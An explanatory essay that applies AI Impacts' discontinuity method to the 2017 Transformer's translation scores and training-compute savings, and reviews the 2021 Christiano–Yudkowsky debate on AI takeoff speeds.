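# Was the 2017 Transformer a discontinuous jump in AI progress?

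## What counts as a discontinuity, and what the Transformer changed

The Transformer is a design for neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI. A team at Google built it for machine translation, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported record translation scores with a fraction of the usual training compute. Today's large language models are based on this design, so AI forecasters use it as a test case for whether a single algorithmic idea can cause a sudden, large gain in capability.

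The dispute behind the test case is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition that later writers often use. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, which doubles world output about every 25 years. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI should be easier to build, so it should come earlier and already have a large effect. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects no such four-year doubling. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks regulation could keep useful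 AI out of the economy until very late. He also thinks the decisive system will probably come from someone finding a missing ingredient, much as there was no slightly worse atomic bomb before the atomic bomb.

A fast takeoff has little historical precedent. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the future of AI, applied Christiano's test to estimates of past world output. World output failed the test between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. Takeoff speed matters for preparation because a slow takeoff lets people test weaker systems and gives governments time to react, while a fast one requires the safety work to be ready beforehand.

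AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses a "one algorithm" argument that a single idea could cause a discontinuity in progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers may find it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress. AI Impacts replies that discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would change its mind if it had strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. The Transformer is a fairly simple idea, so its effect on the trend is relevant to whether simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

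### Measuring a discontinuity

A discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure of progress well above what its past trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns this into a number of years. The researcher picks a metric, decides whether its history looks linear or exponential, and takes the average rate of progress up to the last data point before the advance. The size of the discontinuity is then

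$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0),$$

where $y_0$ is the last value before the advance, $y_1$ the new value, $r$ the earlier rate per year, and $t_1 - t_0$ the number of years between the two points. For an exponential trend, $y$ stands for the logarithm of the measure. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that a long standstill followed by a catch-up to the old trend scores zero.

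Chess shows how much judgment it takes to identify a discontinuity. AI Impacts first illustrated its definition with a jump in the ratings of the best chess programs, which it dated to 2007 and estimated at a little over five years of progress. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts a four-year jump in 2008 and attributes part of it to new hardware, because the rating body had moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a stronger program appeared. Any comparison of AI systems can confuse better ideas with more computing power in the same way.

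Neither figure for chess is large by the standards of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the parent project, which grew until 2020. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals 100 or more. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. The project found ten events that robustly produced more than a century of progress on at least one metric, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities.

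AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas and found a large robust discontinuity in 12 of them. These discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, but they accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions through social media, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, then chose cases that looked discontinuous, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more per trend, while measures close to the whole purpose of a product averaged 0.3, none of them large. A translation score seems to belong in the second group, though that group had only six trends.

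Machine translation is not among the 38. The nearest case is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that mislabelled 16.4% of images in a 2012 contest, when every earlier entry had got at least a quarter wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that advance at three, four or six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether one extrapolates the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, so there is too little data to tell which is right. The method is also awkward to apply to AI, because dividing by the earlier rate makes any given gain look small in a field that was already moving fast, and a ten-year threshold is hard to meet on benchmarks that are only a few years old.

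### Four meanings of "jump"

AI Impacts measures jumps in a metric, so whether something counts as a discontinuity can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly more cost-effective than earlier explosives.

An invention can also make the trend steeper afterwards, with or without a jump at the start. AI Impacts records such changes for individual trends, but its measure of a discontinuity's size excludes them. The land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164, starting just after the first jet-propelled vehicle, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The method also starts a new trend at the third point of a faster run, so later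 gains no longer count as departures from the trend.

Another kind of jump is a jump in spending. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* models an AI's capability as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In that model, a tenfold larger budget and a tenfold better algorithm have the same effect. A new design may also attract money if it makes large training runs more rewarding, and a graph of capability alone can't separate the effect of the extra spending from that of the design itself.

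The last kind of discontinuity is a jump in AI's effects on the world. The same presentation distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact grows. A related report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, measures takeoff by capability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Capability and impact can grow at different rates. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part grows gradually but is too small to show up in total output until it is close to transformative. Progress in that economy is smooth but still fails Christiano's test. A translation record is at most a jump in a metric, so drawing a conclusion about takeoff from it requires several more steps.

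### Translation before the Transformer

The leading translators before 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. Google's 2016 production system, for example, used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks whose memory can last over many steps. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an encoder of eight LSTM layers that reads a source sentence of $M$ words or word fragments and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers, giving $x_1, \ldots, x_M$. A decoder of eight more layers then writes the translation one fragment at a time, each time estimating the probability of every possible next fragment from the source sentence and the translation so far.

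Attention connects the two. Before each new fragment, a small neural network compares the decoder's current state with every source vector $x_t$ and gives it a relevance score $s_t$. An operation called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted sum $a$:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s_k}}, \qquad a = \sum_{t=1}^{M} p_t\, x_t.$$

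If three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first word dominates but the others still contribute. Attention predated the Transformer by three years. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added it to recurrent translators so that the encoder no longer had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector.

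Recurrence slows training because an LSTM layer cannot process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, while the graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks are fast because they do thousands of operations at once. Wu and colleagues partly got around this by placing each layer on its own GPU, so that an upper layer could start on the first word while the layer below worked on the second. This limited their use of layers that read a sentence in both directions, which give better context but must finish the whole sentence before the next layer can begin. They made only the bottom encoder layer read both ways, because if every layer had done so, only two GPUs could have worked in parallel. Training one basic English-to-French model still took about six days on 96 GPUs.

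### What the Transformer removed

Vaswani and colleagues kept the encoder, the decoder and the attention between them, and took out the recurrent layers. Attention now does their work as well: every position in a sentence draws directly on the other positions in the same sentence, which is called self-attention. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

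For each position, the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors, one row per position. The superscript $T$ means that the rows and columns of $K$ are swapped, so that the product $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A large dot product means high relevance. Softmax turns each row of these scores into weights, as in the LSTM translator, and multiplying by $V$ gives each position its weighted average of the values.

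The remaining symbol, $d_k$, is the length of a query or key. It is 64 in the standard model, so the network divides every score by 8. If the entries of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, long vectors would give extreme scores, softmax would put almost all the weight on one position, and the network would learn very slowly.

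The standard model runs eight of these attention operations in parallel in each attention layer, with different learned matrices, and joins the results. A small conventional network then processes each position separately. The encoder and decoder each stack six such layers. Recurrence had captured word order automatically, but the attention formula does not account for it, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each input vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on the vector's position.

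Nothing in the formula for one position has to wait for the result at another. During training the correct translation is already available, so the decoder can make its predictions for all positions at once, while a mask sets the weights on later words to zero and stops it from copying the answer. (In use, the decoder still writes one fragment after another. The speed-up is in training.) Vaswani and colleagues set out the difference for a sequence of $n$ positions with vectors of length $d$:

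| | Recurrent layer | Convolutional layer, window of width $k$ | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that must run in sequence | $O(n)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Longest path between two positions | $O(n)$ | $O(\log_k n)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Arithmetic per layer | $O(nd^2)$ | $O(knd^2)$ | $O(n^2d)$ |

The notation $O(n)$ means that a quantity grows in proportion to $n$, and $O(1)$ means that it stays constant. When a sentence doubles in length, a recurrent layer needs twice as many consecutive steps, but a self-attention layer needs no more than before. The path length is the number of steps information must pass through to get from one word to another, and networks learn connections over short paths more easily.

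Self-attention needs less total arithmetic than recurrence when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which was usual for single sentences, and more when the text is very long. The Transformer was also not the first translation model to train in parallel. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words within a sliding window, already did so, and two such translators, ByteNet and ConvS2S, came before it, so LSTMs alone are the wrong baseline for measuring the jump. Self-attention added a direct link between any two words, however far apart.

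### Scores and costs

Researchers compare translation systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human reference translations, based on the short runs of words they share. BLEU is a rough guide to translation quality. When Wu and colleagues trained their system further to raise BLEU directly, its English-to-French score rose by almost a point, but human raters did not find the translations better.

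Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. Vaswani and colleagues estimated it by multiplying training time, number of GPUs and an assumed speed per GPU. For Google's LSTM system, six days on 96 GPUs at 2.8 trillion operations per second each comes to about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, the figure they give. This apparently leaves out about three more days in which Wu and colleagues tuned the model for BLEU.

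The best LSTM scores came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. Google's ensemble had eight models, which brought its estimated training compute to $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. How much less compute the Transformer needed therefore depends heavily on whether one compares it with a single LSTM model or with all eight.

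## How large the jump was in translation and text prediction

### Translation quality in years of progress

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on sentences from WMT 2014, a translation contest whose test set researchers kept using for years. Record scores from different years are therefore roughly comparable and can be used to estimate how far the Transformer was ahead of trend. AI Impacts did not include the Transformer in its case studies, so the calculation here only illustrates its method.

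| Date | Record system | English-to-German BLEU | English-to-French BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | Best contest entries | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| August 2015 | Ensemble of eight LSTMs with attention | 23.0 | |
| June 2016 | Ensemble of eight deeper LSTMs | | 40.4 |
| September 2016 | Google's LSTM system, ensemble of eight | 26.30 | 41.16 |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S, ensemble of eight | 26.36 | 41.29 |
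| June 2017 | Large Transformer, single model | 28.4 | 41.8 |

The best 2014 entries assembled translations from stored pairs of phrases. Neural networks were still catching up. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a BLEU score of 34.81 on English-to-French for an ensemble of five LSTMs.

On English-to-German, the record rose by 5.66 points in the 2.9 years before the Transformer, or about 1.95 points a year. The Transformer then added 2.04 points within a month (0.08 years), so the size of the discontinuity is

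$$D = \frac{28.4 - 26.36}{1.95} - 0.08 \approx 1.0 \text{ year}.$$

On English-to-French, scores had been rising by 1.48 points a year, and the Transformer added 0.51 points, which comes to about three months of progress. Both results are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

These figures depend on which earlier results one uses. ConvS2S barely beat Google's LSTM system, so the German record rose very little in eight months. Extrapolating from those eight months alone gives a rate of 0.09 points a year and a discontinuity of more than twenty years. The trend from 2014 to September 2016, which leaves out ConvS2S, is a better guide because it rests on two years of data rather than two nearly equal scores. By that measure, the Transformer was only about a month ahead of trend on German and about five months behind it on French.

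The French gain is also smaller than the differences that scoring methods can produce. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le rescored the best 2014 entry with their own procedure and got 37.0, while the contest's website listed 35.8. The Transformer's French score also varies between versions of the paper. The later version has 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its text, and the conference version has 41.0 throughout. A score of 41.0 would be a record for a single model but below both earlier ensembles, so there would be no French discontinuity. The German score is 28.4 in both versions, but a separate abstract in the conference's records lists 27.5, which would halve the German discontinuity to about six months.

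### Savings in training compute

The case for a jump is stronger on cost. Vaswani and colleagues compared the Transformer with earlier systems on both score and estimated training compute:

| System | German BLEU | German FLOPs | French BLEU | French FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, single | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S, single | 25.16 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 40.46 | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
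| Mixture of experts, single | 26.03 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 40.56 | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Google's LSTM system, ensemble | 26.30 | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 41.16 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.29 | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

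On English-to-German translation, the base Transformer beat every earlier system. It used about 55 times less compute than the ensemble of Google's LSTMs and 23 times less than the ConvS2S ensemble, but only 6 times less than the mixture of experts, an LSTM network that sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks, and 3 times less than a single ConvS2S model. Most of the difference between the large and small ratios is because training an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as training one.

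Ensembling also used compute inefficiently. In *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017), a ConvS2S model scored 39.41 on French after two weeks on eight GPUs, and a larger one scored 40.51 after about 37 days, a gain of 1.1 points for 2.6 times the compute. Combining eight of the larger models added only 0.9 points for eight times the compute. A comparison with ensembles therefore partly reflects how inefficiently the older record holders gained their last point.

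On French, the base Transformer scored below every earlier single model in the table, so its low compute use is weak evidence of efficiency at equal quality. The large Transformer is a better comparison because it scored 41.8 BLEU, higher than those models and the ensembles. It used about 50 times less compute than the ensembles and 5 to 7 times less than the single models.

All these compute figures are estimated from training times and assumed chip speeds. For the base Transformer, twelve hours on eight P100 chips at 9.5 trillion operations per second comes to $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. For ConvS2S on German, 18.5 days on one M40 chip at 6 trillion operations per second comes to $9.6 \times 10^{18}$. This method counts the time a chip spends waiting as if it were calculating, so it measures hardware use more than arithmetic. Part of the Transformer's advantage is that its chips spend less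 time waiting.

Other ways of reading the same table give speed-ups ranging from none to more than 300-fold. For example, dividing BLEU by FLOPs puts the large Transformer level with the mixture of experts on German, and puts the base Transformer about 310 times ahead of Google's LSTM ensemble on French, even though the ensemble translated better. This measure ignores diminishing returns, so it also rates the base Transformer almost seven times better than the large one.

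One can instead compare how much each design improved with additional compute. Going from the base to the large Transformer added 1.1 points on German for $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ extra FLOPs, while going from one of Google's LSTMs to eight added 1.7 points for $1.6 \times 10^{20}$. The Transformer therefore gained about 5 times as much per extra FLOP on German, and the same calculation gives about 145 times on French. But this compares enlarging a network with combining copies of one, and the results for the two languages differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate of the design's efficiency.

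A cleaner method is to fix the translation quality and compare the compute needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for English-to-French, using information from the Transformer's developers about when their models passed earlier scores. The base Transformer matched the 2014 LSTM translator about 20% of the way through its training, after roughly $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. The LSTM had needed $4.0 \times 10^{19}$, or 61 times as much. A large Transformer matched Google's 2016 system 68% of the way through its training, with a ninth of the compute that system had needed.

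A 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years averages about fourfold a year. At that rate, the ninefold reduction would take about 1.6 years. Hernandez and Brown count one year between the two systems, so the Transformer was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. This probably understates the jump, because the average already includes the Transformer. But ConvS2S had already achieved part of the ninefold reduction. Its two-week French training run used about $5.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. One of Google's LSTMs used 2.4 times as much and scored lower before its extra tuning for BLEU.

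### The design or the training recipe

Vaswani and colleagues changed the network's design but also used newer training techniques, some of which mattered in their own tests. On a German development set, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation, lowered the base model's score by 1.2 BLEU. Removing label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the reference answer, lowered it by 0.5. The Transformer beat the best earlier German ensemble by only about two points, so it matters whether older designs would have gained as much from the same techniques.

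Chen, Firat and colleagues tested this at Google in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018). They started from Google's LSTM translator and added label smoothing, layer normalisation (which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range), multi-head attention (several attention operations in parallel) and synchronous training, in which all GPUs update the model together. They also made all six encoder layers read in both directions. They called the result RNMT+ and compared it with the other designs on the same data with the same scoring. The GPU-hours below are their training times multiplied by the number of GPUs.

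| Model | German BLEU | German GPU-hours | French BLEU | French GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 640 | 39.49 | 14,016 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 272 | 39.43 | 1,440 |
| Transformer, large | 27.94 | 768 | 40.73 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 1,280 | 41.00 | 3,840 |

The improved recurrent network beat the large Transformer on both languages, ten months after the Transformer appeared. Before tuning for BLEU, Google's original LSTM had scored 24.67 on German and 38.95 on French, so the changes added about 3.8 and 2 points without removing recurrence. The older design could therefore achieve most of the Transformer's gain in quality.

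The Transformer still trained faster. RNMT+ took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours on German and twice as many on French. The difference came from how well each design used the GPUs, not from the amount of arithmetic. Chen and colleagues counted 28.1 billion operations for one pass through RNMT+ and 31.2 billion for the large Transformer, and the two models went through the training data about the same number of times. The GPU-hour ratios are much smaller than the 23 or 55 in the original comparison, though the two models were not exactly equal in quality, since RNMT+ translated slightly better.

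Two things limit this result as evidence against a jump. First, Chen and colleagues did not train a small RNMT+, so they had no recurrent model to compare with the base Transformer, which needed by far the least compute to train. The base Transformer matched ConvS2S on French with about a tenth of the GPU-hours, although they had not tuned ConvS2S further for that language. Second, RNMT+ used multi-head attention, which came from Vaswani and colleagues, and removing it lowered the French score by 0.6 points. RNMT+ may therefore have done better than recurrent networks would have without the Transformer.

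Chen and colleagues also combined the designs. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, slightly above either design alone, while a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.92. Self-attention seems to have helped most with encoding the source sentence, and recurrence remained useful for generating the translation.

### Text prediction

The Transformer was first used for translation and later for language models, which predict the next word of a text. A common test for language models was the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Researchers score models on it by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Record perplexities fell fairly smoothly from at least 2014 and kept falling at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first Transformer language models appeared.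 The Transformer's arrival is therefore hard to detect from these scores alone.

This is some evidence against a sudden jump, but the benchmark is a weak test. The usual online collection of its record scores goes back only to about 2013, so the baseline is too short to rule out a faster trend after 2017. A graph of record scores also combines all designs, so continued progress by recurrent networks could hide a slow start for Transformers.

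The benchmark is also very small. The *Wall Street Journal* portion has about 40,000 training sentences, compared with 36 million sentence pairs for English-to-French translation. A large model can memorise so little text, and a design that reduces the computation needed for large training runs is unlikely to show much advantage. Vaswani and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained a Transformer to mark the grammatical structure of sentences, a task called parsing. Trained on only the 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, below the 91.7 of a recurrent model trained on the same data. With about 17 million additional sentences, it scored 92.7, above the previous best of 92.1 for systems trained with extra text in that way.

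## What Christiano and Yudkowsky concluded from it in 2021

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that past AI applications, which he considered the closest analogies to AGI, owed relatively little to key insights. He asked people who expect a fast takeoff to name the historical cases they had in mind. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat. His cases included humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He replied to the sentence about AI applications with "Transformers as the key to text prediction?"

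The Transformer came up again in a later conversation, when Christiano explained what would count as evidence against his view. He rejected the step from LSTMs to Transformers as an example because the measured effect was too small. He would have been surprised if Transformers had improved with scale and LSTMs had not. He added that the size of jump that would surprise him was shrinking, and that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on compute.

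Yudkowsky thought he would easily win a bet on those terms and asked whether the Transformer would have passed the test in 2017. Christiano first guessed that it would not. He then looked at the original translation results and read them as a gain of about 100-fold for German and 10-fold for French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view, though only one data point among many. He still did not expect more gains of that size.

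Yudkowsky suggested having someone check the number, as he would for any surprising claim in a paper. The number was too high, since the German ratio is only about 55 even against Google's ensemble of eight LSTMs. Christiano had also said that the right comparison is with the best system built at the time by people who missed the idea. Against the best single models of the time, the Transformer used 3 to 7 times less compute. It also translated better, so the gain at equal quality was probably somewhat larger. This gain is close to Christiano's threshold of four, so he probably conceded more than the data required.

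### Why Christiano expected such gains to shrink

Christiano's argument has three steps:

1. A group can make a giant improvement if it is large compared with all earlier work on the problem. A group that is small by that standard needs luck or unusual talent, and its chances get worse as the field grows.
2. Fields grow more crowded as the money at stake in them rises.
3. Gains from clever ideas by small groups should therefore shrink. AlexNet was a big one, the Transformer was much smaller, and later ones should be smaller still.

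On this basis, he guessed that the most to expect from one idea in machine translation was already worth less than a 10-fold increase in compute, and falling, though he said he knew little about the field. He expected other fields to drop below that level by the time they were as crowded as translation. For the tasks through which AI would transform the world, he expected any single idea to be worth less than a doubling of compute. If DeepMind matched Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, on translation the following year with a tenth of the compute, he would count that as significant evidence against his view.

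He also argued that spending on training runs was rising so quickly in 2021 that a new method could often run at a far larger scale than the old one ever had. But a hundredfold increase in spending is easy when it brings the cost to \$1 million, hard at \$100 million, and possible only for the most important tasks at \$10 billion. Once most experiments are near the limit of what anyone can afford, a new method can no longer gain an advantage by running at ten times the scale.

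Yudkowsky expected more gains as big as the Transformer's. He thought that many more such ideas remained to be found, and that existing methods stop improving at some scale, so progress needs new ones. He expected AGI to take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four, rather than just more layers on current designs. He was less confident that anyone was looking for these insights, since companies can pay researchers to do work with a more predictable payoff. He allowed for large gains without predicting when they would come, which makes his view harder to test than Christiano's. He also pointed out that an important idea might at first be only slightly better than the old method, then become 4 or 10 times as efficient a couple of years later with the help of further inventions. That makes it unclear how much of the gain to credit to the original idea.

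They also looked for signs that did not require measuring compute. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI had greatly accelerated the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing by 7% a year. He later said such a proof would not surprise him much, because he guessed that formal mathematics was somewhere in the middle of the range of useful things AI could do.

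The Transformer only partly fits the claim that small groups make large gains in uncrowded fields. The paper has just eight authors, one of whom, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, according to Vaswani and colleagues. But by 2017, Google, Baidu and the translation company Systran had all built large-scale neural translation systems. The eight were also insiders. They worked at the company that had built the leading LSTM translator, and two of them, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, later helped Chen and colleagues improve it. Still, neural translation was only about three years old, and Christiano thought that people were not yet taking it very seriously.

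Whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. One commenter on the debate objected that this makes the theory too easy to defend against counterexamples. If a small team built transformative AI with some new technique, a defender could say that AI was crowded but the new technique's own field was not. Another commenter replied that narrow fields should indeed be jumpier, because a broad field averages over many narrow ones. The first agreed, but thought that a few innovations have so much more impact than the rest that even the average would jump. To test the theory, someone has to name the field in advance, as Christiano did with translation.

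Few people would dispute that AI was getting more crowded, but it is less clear that crowding causes gains to shrink. The same commenter suggested that people may instead join a field because it offers many small, profitable improvements. If so, crowding is evidence of the progress available today, but it is little evidence of whether a large idea is still to come.

The evidence that jumps are shrinking is thin. By AI Impacts' method, AlexNet was three to six years ahead of trend and the Transformer about one year ahead on German. Christiano expected that order, but these are only two cases. AlphaFold came later, and Christiano thought it was probably a bigger gain than the Transformer. He attributed this to how little earlier work there had been on the problem. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had used about 20 researchers where earlier efforts had one to three, but he doubted that the smaller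 teams would have come anywhere near the result even with 1,000 times the compute. AlphaFold is therefore compatible with Christiano's theory, but the theory must then allow very large gains wherever few people have tried.

### Whether the Transformer was a single insight

The "one algorithm" argument depends on cases where a single idea produced a large gain. Christiano thought the history of the Transformer was a lot like "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". He had asked Yudkowsky whether Transformers were a big insight and, in brackets, whether adding attention to LSTMs was one. Yudkowsky replied that it was hard to deliver a verdict of history, then said "no". It is unclear which of the two questions he was answering with "no".

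The insight Yudkowsky did call big was how to train deep networks without their internal signals growing out of control or dying away. Christiano replied that this looked like an accumulation of small insights from different places, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Yudkowsky agreed that there had been many little inventions and said that none of them, except possibly Transformers, had immediately produced a huge jump for its inventors. He may therefore have seen the Transformer as a fairly small idea with an unusually large immediate effect.

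Most of the Transformer's pieces existed before 2017. Translation systems had used attention since 2014. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016) put attention inside the network that reads the text. Instead of an LSTM's single running memory, the network stored a separate representation of each word and used attention to relate the words to one another. It matched or beat the best existing systems on three tasks, but it was still recurrent. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) describes attention as spreading to many different tasks in 2015 and 2016. Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension and summarisation, and acknowledge that a few models had already used attention without recurrence. They claimed that theirs was the first model to convert one sequence into another using self-attention alone, with neither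 recurrence nor convolution.

"Attention Is All You Need" also combines several smaller ideas. Residual connections, layer normalisation, dropout and label smoothing all came from earlier work. So did dot-product attention, apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Dot-product attention runs much faster than the small scoring network in earlier translators because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. Removing recurrence had created a problem, because a single attention operation averages over positions and so blurs the details. Multi-head attention, which was new, solved this problem. The sine and cosine patterns for word order mattered little, since learned position vectors like those in ConvS2S gave nearly identical results.

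The design kept changing after publication. Vaswani and colleagues applied layer normalisation after each step of a layer, but by 2018 Google's public code applied it before each step, and Chen and colleagues found this order very important to the model's performance. Other researchers added some of the Transformer's techniques to older designs. *DTMT* (2018) describes a recurrent translation model that used label smoothing, layer normalisation and a version of the Transformer's position signals, and beat the large Transformer on Chinese-to-English translation.

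Christiano's description is roughly right, though it leaves out the work needed to make the network function without the LSTM. But an idea can have many precursors and still cause a jump. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, flew when earlier machines could not, and it did so without new kinds of material. Whether this applies to the Transformer depends on how well its precursors worked. In translation, they worked almost as well as the Transformer.

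The Transformer fits less well with another of Christiano's expectations. He thinks a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice and invest in it well before it overtakes, which would give forecasters some warning. But the first published Transformer already held the translation record. Self-attention had been used in other applications for over a year, so an attentive researcher had some warning, but there was no series of weaker Transformer translators to extrapolate from.

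### What would have happened without it

Yudkowsky suspected that the translation scores understated the Transformer's importance. He thought the older methods would probably have failed or stopped improving if researchers had scaled them up to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first Transformer language model. Christiano replied that almost any method does badly far beyond the scale it was developed for unless people keep adjusting it, so he thought the fair comparison was with an LSTM that had received years of further work.

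Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pressed the point in the comments. He said that LSTMs almost never have more than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because larger ones gain too little from the extra compute. Without Transformers, he argued, OpenAI might have spent \$10 million on a giant recurrent language model, gotten poor results, and given up, and the field would then have matured and stalled. He thought we can observe this counterfactual "by simply looking", since nobody developed a recurrent network that continued the trend.

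Christiano answered that the outcome depends on what other research people would have done and how well it would have worked, which nobody can observe. Attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by 2017, so he also asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where nobody had taken up attention at all, or one where everyone used it without thinking of self-attention. He thought Gwern might be right about the consequences in some such worlds, but he found those worlds implausible and therefore less interesting than the Transformer's actual impact, which he agreed was large.

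Christiano has the stronger argument here. Once Transformers worked, researchers had much less reason to improve recurrent networks, so the lack of a great recurrent language model after 2017 is weak evidence that one was impossible. Gwern's parameter figure is also too low, since Chen and colleagues' improved LSTM translator had 379 million, slightly more than the large Transformer they compared it with. But that translator used multi-head attention, taken from the Transformer, and good results at one size do not show that recurrent networks would have kept improving with much more compute. That depends on their scaling exponent, which measures how fast error falls as training compute grows.

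Even if Gwern is right about the stall, that alone does not imply a fast takeoff. Christiano said he would expect one if AI researchers had budgets of $10^{30}$ FLOPs while their methods had stopped improving at $10^{25}$, and a new idea then gave more than a tenfold speed-up. The new method could use the spare compute immediately. He did not think the Transformer was an example of this, and he expected such gaps to become rarer as fields scale up. Gwern replied that the gap would have kept growing until someone found the Transformer. So a late discovery could cause a much larger jump than the same discovery made early, and the 2017 jump may have been modest partly because the idea came early.

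### Whether ships and bridges are evidence about AI

Christiano thought jumps were unlikely partly because of the history of other technologies, such as the ships and bridges in AI Impacts' data. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether that history was relevant to AI. He could not see why a world with an undiscovered algorithm that can do science at a human level without huge amounts of compute should also have more sudden changes in the size of ships or the length of bridges.

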